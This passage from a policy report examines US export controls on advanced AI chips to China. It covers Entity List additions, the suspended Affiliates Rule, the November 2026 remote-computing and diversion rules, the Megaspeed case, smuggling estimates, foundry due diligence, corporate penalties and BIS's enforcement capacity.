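| March 2023 | Inspur, a server maker | Acquiring US goods for military modernization |
| October 2023 | Biren and Moore Threads, designers of AI chips | Chips usable for advanced weapons and surveillance |
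| January 2025 | Sophgo | Advanced chips, and risk of diversion to Huawei |
| March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Inspur subsidiaries | AI models, chips and supercomputers for military use |
| September 2025 | Fudan Microelectronics | Supplying the military and security services |

Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, Sophgo and Fudan Microelectronics all have footnote 4. The committee gave Fudan Microelectronics the footnote in BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) for helping to produce high-performance chips, including chips for AI. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are not in the table because BIS has not listed them.

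The effect of a listing on a company is difficult to measure because BIS tends to choose companies that are growing fast and have government support. Cambricon, an extreme case, lost access to TSMC, yet its revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier. Much of this growth probably came from controls on other companies' products, since Chinese customers who could not get Nvidia's chips needed a substitute.

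The evidence on American suppliers is better. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues matched Chinese targets of export controls with their US suppliers. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what the market would predict, a loss of \$857 million for the average supplier and \$130 billion in total. Their bank lending, profitability and employment also declined. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not targets, perhaps because they expected further restrictions, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced the lost business at home or in allied countries. These results show that controls cost American companies money, but not whether the controls achieved their purpose of making listed Chinese companies fall behind technologically.

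### New names and unlisted subsidiaries

The list identifies entities by name and address, both of which are easy to change. BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology in February 2015 because the university had used American chips in supercomputers believed to support nuclear explosive simulations. The university kept buying under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University" from four unlisted addresses, and BIS did not add that alias until June 2019. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the example of Tenco Technology. BIS listed the company in 2019 for trying to obtain US electronics for Iranian weapons and had to revise the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept changing its name.

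A listed company can also obtain American goods through an unlisted firm. In September 2025 BIS listed two Chinese firms that had acquired American chipmaking equipment for listed subsidiaries of SMIC, China's largest foundry, without the required licenses. Former executives of a listed company can start a new one that is not yet listed. The New York Times reported in 2024 that former Sugon executives had started a server maker, Nettrix, within months of Sugon's listing. Nettrix was able to work with American suppliers until BIS listed it in March 2025.

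BIS deliberately left out subsidiaries, which created a bigger gap. Under its "legally distinct" standard, a listing covered a company's branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones. SenseTime told investors before its 2021 share sale that the restrictions applied to one Beijing subsidiary and not to the rest of the group. Exporters were supposed to watch for signs that an unlisted subsidiary was passing goods to its listed parent, but could otherwise sell to it.

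On September 29, 2025, BIS replaced this standard with the Affiliates Rule. *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed entities own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. Their shares count together, so the rule covers a company owned 30 percent by one listed entity and 20 percent by another. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

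The Hygon companies show how the Affiliates Rule differs from listing by name. Sugon owned most of the Hygon holding company, which owned most of a chip-design firm in Chengdu. BIS had to name both in 2019, but the Affiliates Rule would have covered them automatically. The rule would not have covered the third affiliate, a joint venture in which AMD held 51 percent, so BIS would still have had to list it.

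The rule also made compliance harder. Exporters could no longer just search the government's list for a customer's name. They also had to find out who owned the customer, and they could be penalized for an honest mistake. An exporter unsure of the ownership share had to determine it, find a license exception or apply for a license. BIS argued that companies already did this work for Treasury sanctions, which use the same 50 percent test. But many more exporters sell to Chinese technology companies than to targets of Treasury sanctions, and ownership records in China can be hard to obtain. The starting date was also confusing. BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) announced that the restrictions would generally begin after 60 days, but the rule took effect immediately and delayed them only for certain transactions.

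Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the Affiliates Rule extended controls to 20,000 companies in China. Within two weeks, Beijing retaliated by announcing license requirements for foreign-made goods that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with its own 50 percent ownership test. After President Trump and President Xi met in Busan at the end of October, both governments suspended their new rules for a year. BIS has since extended its suspension to January 10, 2027, when the rule will come back into force unless BIS acts again.

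The suspension matters less for the fastest AI chips than one might expect from the figure of 20,000, because the headquarters requirement already covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries everywhere. It leaves a larger gap for everything below the 3A090 limits and for companies that conceal their Chinese ownership.

### The pace of additions

BIS also stopped adding names for a time. By Koren and Spicher's count, it added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. After adding 29 entries in October 2025, it added none up to June 26, 2026, the longest gap since 2008. At the earlier pace, it would have published about seven rounds of additions in that time. Koren and Spicher attribute the pause to the truce with China and argue that the list loses value when it stops growing, because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries. Counting rounds is a crude measure, since a round can include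 one important company or dozens of minor ones. But the Affiliates Rule was suspended during the pause, so for those eight months BIS used neither of its two main ways of keeping up with new subsidiaries and intermediaries.

BIS was adding companies again by November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, and six other firms in Southeast Asia over the risk that they would divert AI chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS does not state in the rule that any diversion took place. One of the seven is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Because the Affiliates Rule was still suspended, BIS had to list the Megaspeed companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand individually.

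## Remote computing, diversion and enforcement

A Chinese company that cannot import a controlled chip may still be able to rent one in another country, buy one through an intermediary, or have a foreign foundry make a chip that the company designed. Using an intermediary to avoid a license requirement was always illegal, but renting was mostly legal until November 2026.

### Renting chips abroad

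The EAR control the movement of goods, software and technology. When a customer in Beijing runs a program on a server in Malaysia, the server does not move and the customer receives only the results. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power in this way was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A decade later, the same position let Chinese developers rent chips that they could not buy. BIS warned in May 2025 that a chip exporter might need a license if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese customers who intended to use them for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

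The new section 744.24 of the regulations requires a license to ship or transfer chips if the party doing so knows that a data center will use them to give companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the processing performance of all the chips involved. The section still does not treat renting as an export. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is 758 chips, or about 95 servers of eight chips. For the newer B200, the limit is about 333 chips.

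A cluster of 758 H200s is small by the standards of leading AI developers, but it could train DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training V3 in 2024 took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing speed as H200s.

BIS also counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator with several connected sites may have to count them together. The firm suggests that such operators consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest.

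Officials will review these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that Tencent would face for H200s in its own data center in Malaysia. The rule also appears not to cover data centers in the United States, because chips that never leave the country are not exported.

BIS excluded "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that shoppers and social media users see, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exclusion spares Chinese shopping and video apps with many foreign users. It also makes the rule harder to enforce. An operator can look up where a customer has its headquarters, but it is harder to check what the customer uses the chips for, because the same chips can switch from running a recommender system to training a language model.

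Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS says those that do not will "face future export restrictions". They must have the license by that date, not just have applied for it, and officials normally also have 90 days to decide an application or send it to the President.

The rule also comments on the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". BIS describes the new control as a logical extension of existing ones, but operators had good reason to think they didn't need a license just to rent out computing power, since BIS had twice taken that position. BIS would have a stronger case where a Chinese company effectively controlled the chips, because the 2023 headquarters requirement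 would then apply.

### Buying through intermediaries

Until November 2026, an exporter could generally send AI chips to a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia without a license, unless it knew or had reason to know that they would end up with a Chinese company. BIS might not hear of the buyer until after the chips had arrived. BIS now requires a license to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, so officials can review the buyer before the chips are shipped. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

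Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, so American cloud companies can keep building data centers in Malaysia. Accounts differ on who must file the required reports on these shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the US-headquartered companies file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster says the party shipping or transferring the chips reports. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so an American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia still needs a license to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese customers.

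BIS also threatened import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. The threat gives their governments a reason to investigate, but a new license requirement would also burden honest buyers there.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer. A joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

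BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay. Delaying a listing during a criminal investigation can make sense, since the listing may alert suspects, but Megaspeed already knew it was under investigation. Until it was listed, other suppliers could still sell to it without the license that a listing would have required.

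The central allegation is that Megaspeed passed Nvidia chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and nobody had been publicly charged by December 1, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). All seven firms were listed solely on the basis of risk.

Alibaba calls the listing of its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) describes corporate records that connect Apex to Megaspeed. In June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment to Apex as security for contractual obligations. The pledge does not show that any chips went to China. If Alibaba was only renting computing power in Malaysia,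 this was probably legal at the time, but Speedmatrix would have needed a license to hand over controlled servers to Apex, even within Malaysia.

Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 licenses, objected that BIS had listed Megaspeed without the footnote that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. BIS replied that it is now illegal to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed without a license, wherever the chip was made. BIS seems right about the fastest chips, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing covers them worldwide, but McGuire's objection holds for slower ones.

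Other governments can go further than BIS. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malaysia is advising its data centers not to host the seven firms or provide them with any services. An Entity List entry does not forbid a Malaysian company from renting them floor space. The US was apparently less cooperative in return. Public Trust Tracker cites a report that Singapore asked Washington for help with its own investigation in September 2025 and received little.

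### How many chips have been diverted

In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. His defense is that Nvidia did not know. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator wants to see the letters in which Commerce may have warned the company. The letters matter because a criminal conviction requires a willful violation, and an exporter that has been warned about a customer can hardly claim ignorance of later diversion.

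There is no official count of smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied heavily on press reports of individual smuggling operations and had to estimate how many others went unreported.

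Criminal cases suggest that the low end is too low. In November 2026, the Justice Department reported charging 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". In one case, in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over about \$2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. At \$25,000 to \$30,000 per chip, every billion dollars would buy 33,000 to 40,000 chips, or somewhat fewer if the price includes the rest of the server. These are allegations and cover more than one year, but the people charged are unlikely to account for most of the trade.

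### Chips made by foreign foundries

Chinese companies may have obtained even more computing power from foundries. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies that ended up with Huawei, which had ordered them through other companies. Huawei's 910C processor uses two such dies, so Huawei would have enough for about a million processors, each with roughly 80 percent of an H100's speed on paper. Some dies will have been lost in packaging, and each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory. Even so, the processors Huawei can make from these dies could easily exceed the computing power of all the chips smuggled in 2024.

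A foundry has trouble preventing this because it makes the die from the customer's design files and may never see the finished product. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a process of roughly 16 nanometers or better, it must now presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. BIS therefore no longer has to prove that the foundry knew what the chip was for. Exporting such a chip to a Chinese designer requires a license, which BIS will probably refuse.

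The 2025 rule offered two main ways to overcome the presumption:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS keeps a list of approved designers, mostly large and well-known companies, and also treated some designers from Taiwan and allied countries as "authorized" while they applied to join it.
- **A small chip.** The foundry, or a packaging company approved by BIS, could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS allowed somewhat higher numbers from 2027 for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

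Transistor count is a reasonable substitute for speed because a foundry can estimate it from the die's area and the manufacturing process. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, while most phone processors have fewer than 30 billion.

In November 2026 BIS narrowed the options for chip designers that are neither approved nor authorized. According to Morrison Foerster, how much a designer loses depends on where it or its ultimate parent is based. BIS aimed the change at places where AI chips require a license, which now include Singapore and Malaysia as well as China. The change closes off some of the ways a Chinese company could order chips through a small design firm in Southeast Asia. However, genuine design firms there may need BIS's approval or a license even for chips unrelated to AI.

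### Penalties

The largest recent penalties for companies mostly concern the tools for designing and making chips, and they came years after the sales.

**Cadence**, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and agreed to pay about \$140 million. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold about \$45 million worth of software and hardware to the "Central South CAD Center", an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. A listing applies to an organization whatever name it uses. As evidence that employees knew who the customer was, prosecutors cited a 2015 email in which one told colleagues to use the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive.

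Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about \$252 million for sending chipmaking machines to SMIC, a Chinese foundry on the Entity List, in 2021 and 2022. The company had started building the machines in Massachusetts and finished them in South Korea, and it treated them as foreign-made. BIS considered them subject to the EAR, so the company needed a license. The penalty was the maximum allowed, twice the machines' value of about \$126 million.

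**Bosch**, the German engineering company, paid about \$36 million in 2026. It had overlooked the foreign direct product rule at its German plants.

Applied Materials and Bosch both misjudged whether the goods were subject to the EAR, which is the first question an exporter faces. Large penalties should make other manufacturers check this more carefully. They are less likely to deter a small trading company that can close before investigators reach it, so the Justice Department's criminal cases against individuals matter more for smuggling.

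### BIS's capacity

BIS has roughly 600 employees to license and police US dual-use exports worldwide. The chips in a single AI data center can be worth many times its annual budget, which stayed at about \$191 million from fiscal 2023 to 2025 before Congress raised it to \$235 million for 2026.

In an end-use check, officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. BIS carried out about 1,500 of these checks in fiscal 2023, covering every kind of controlled item. In 2025, it had one export control officer responsible for Southeast Asia. A check shows where the chips are that day, but the servers can be moved afterward, and inspectors cannot tell from the hardware alone who is using it remotely.

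Licensing has slowed too. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the backlog of applications was the longest in more than three decades. It put the average processing time in fiscal 2023 at 38 days. The November 2026 rule will add applications from five countries and from data centers anywhere that serve Chinese companies. Unless BIS hires more licensing officers, it will have to spend less time on each application or keep exporters waiting longer.

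The government rejects the criticism that it is weak on enforcement. In their joint statement, Commerce and Justice described their record against chip smugglers as "extremely strong" and said monetary penalties had increased eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. They did not explain the calculation. The figure is hard to reconcile with the \$300 million penalty that BIS imposed on the hard-drive maker Seagate in 2023. Eighteen times that amount would be \$5.4 billion, but the Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch penalties total about \$430 million. The 17 criminal defendants are better evidence of an increased effort against smuggling. Senators may soon question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the department's record, since the Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.
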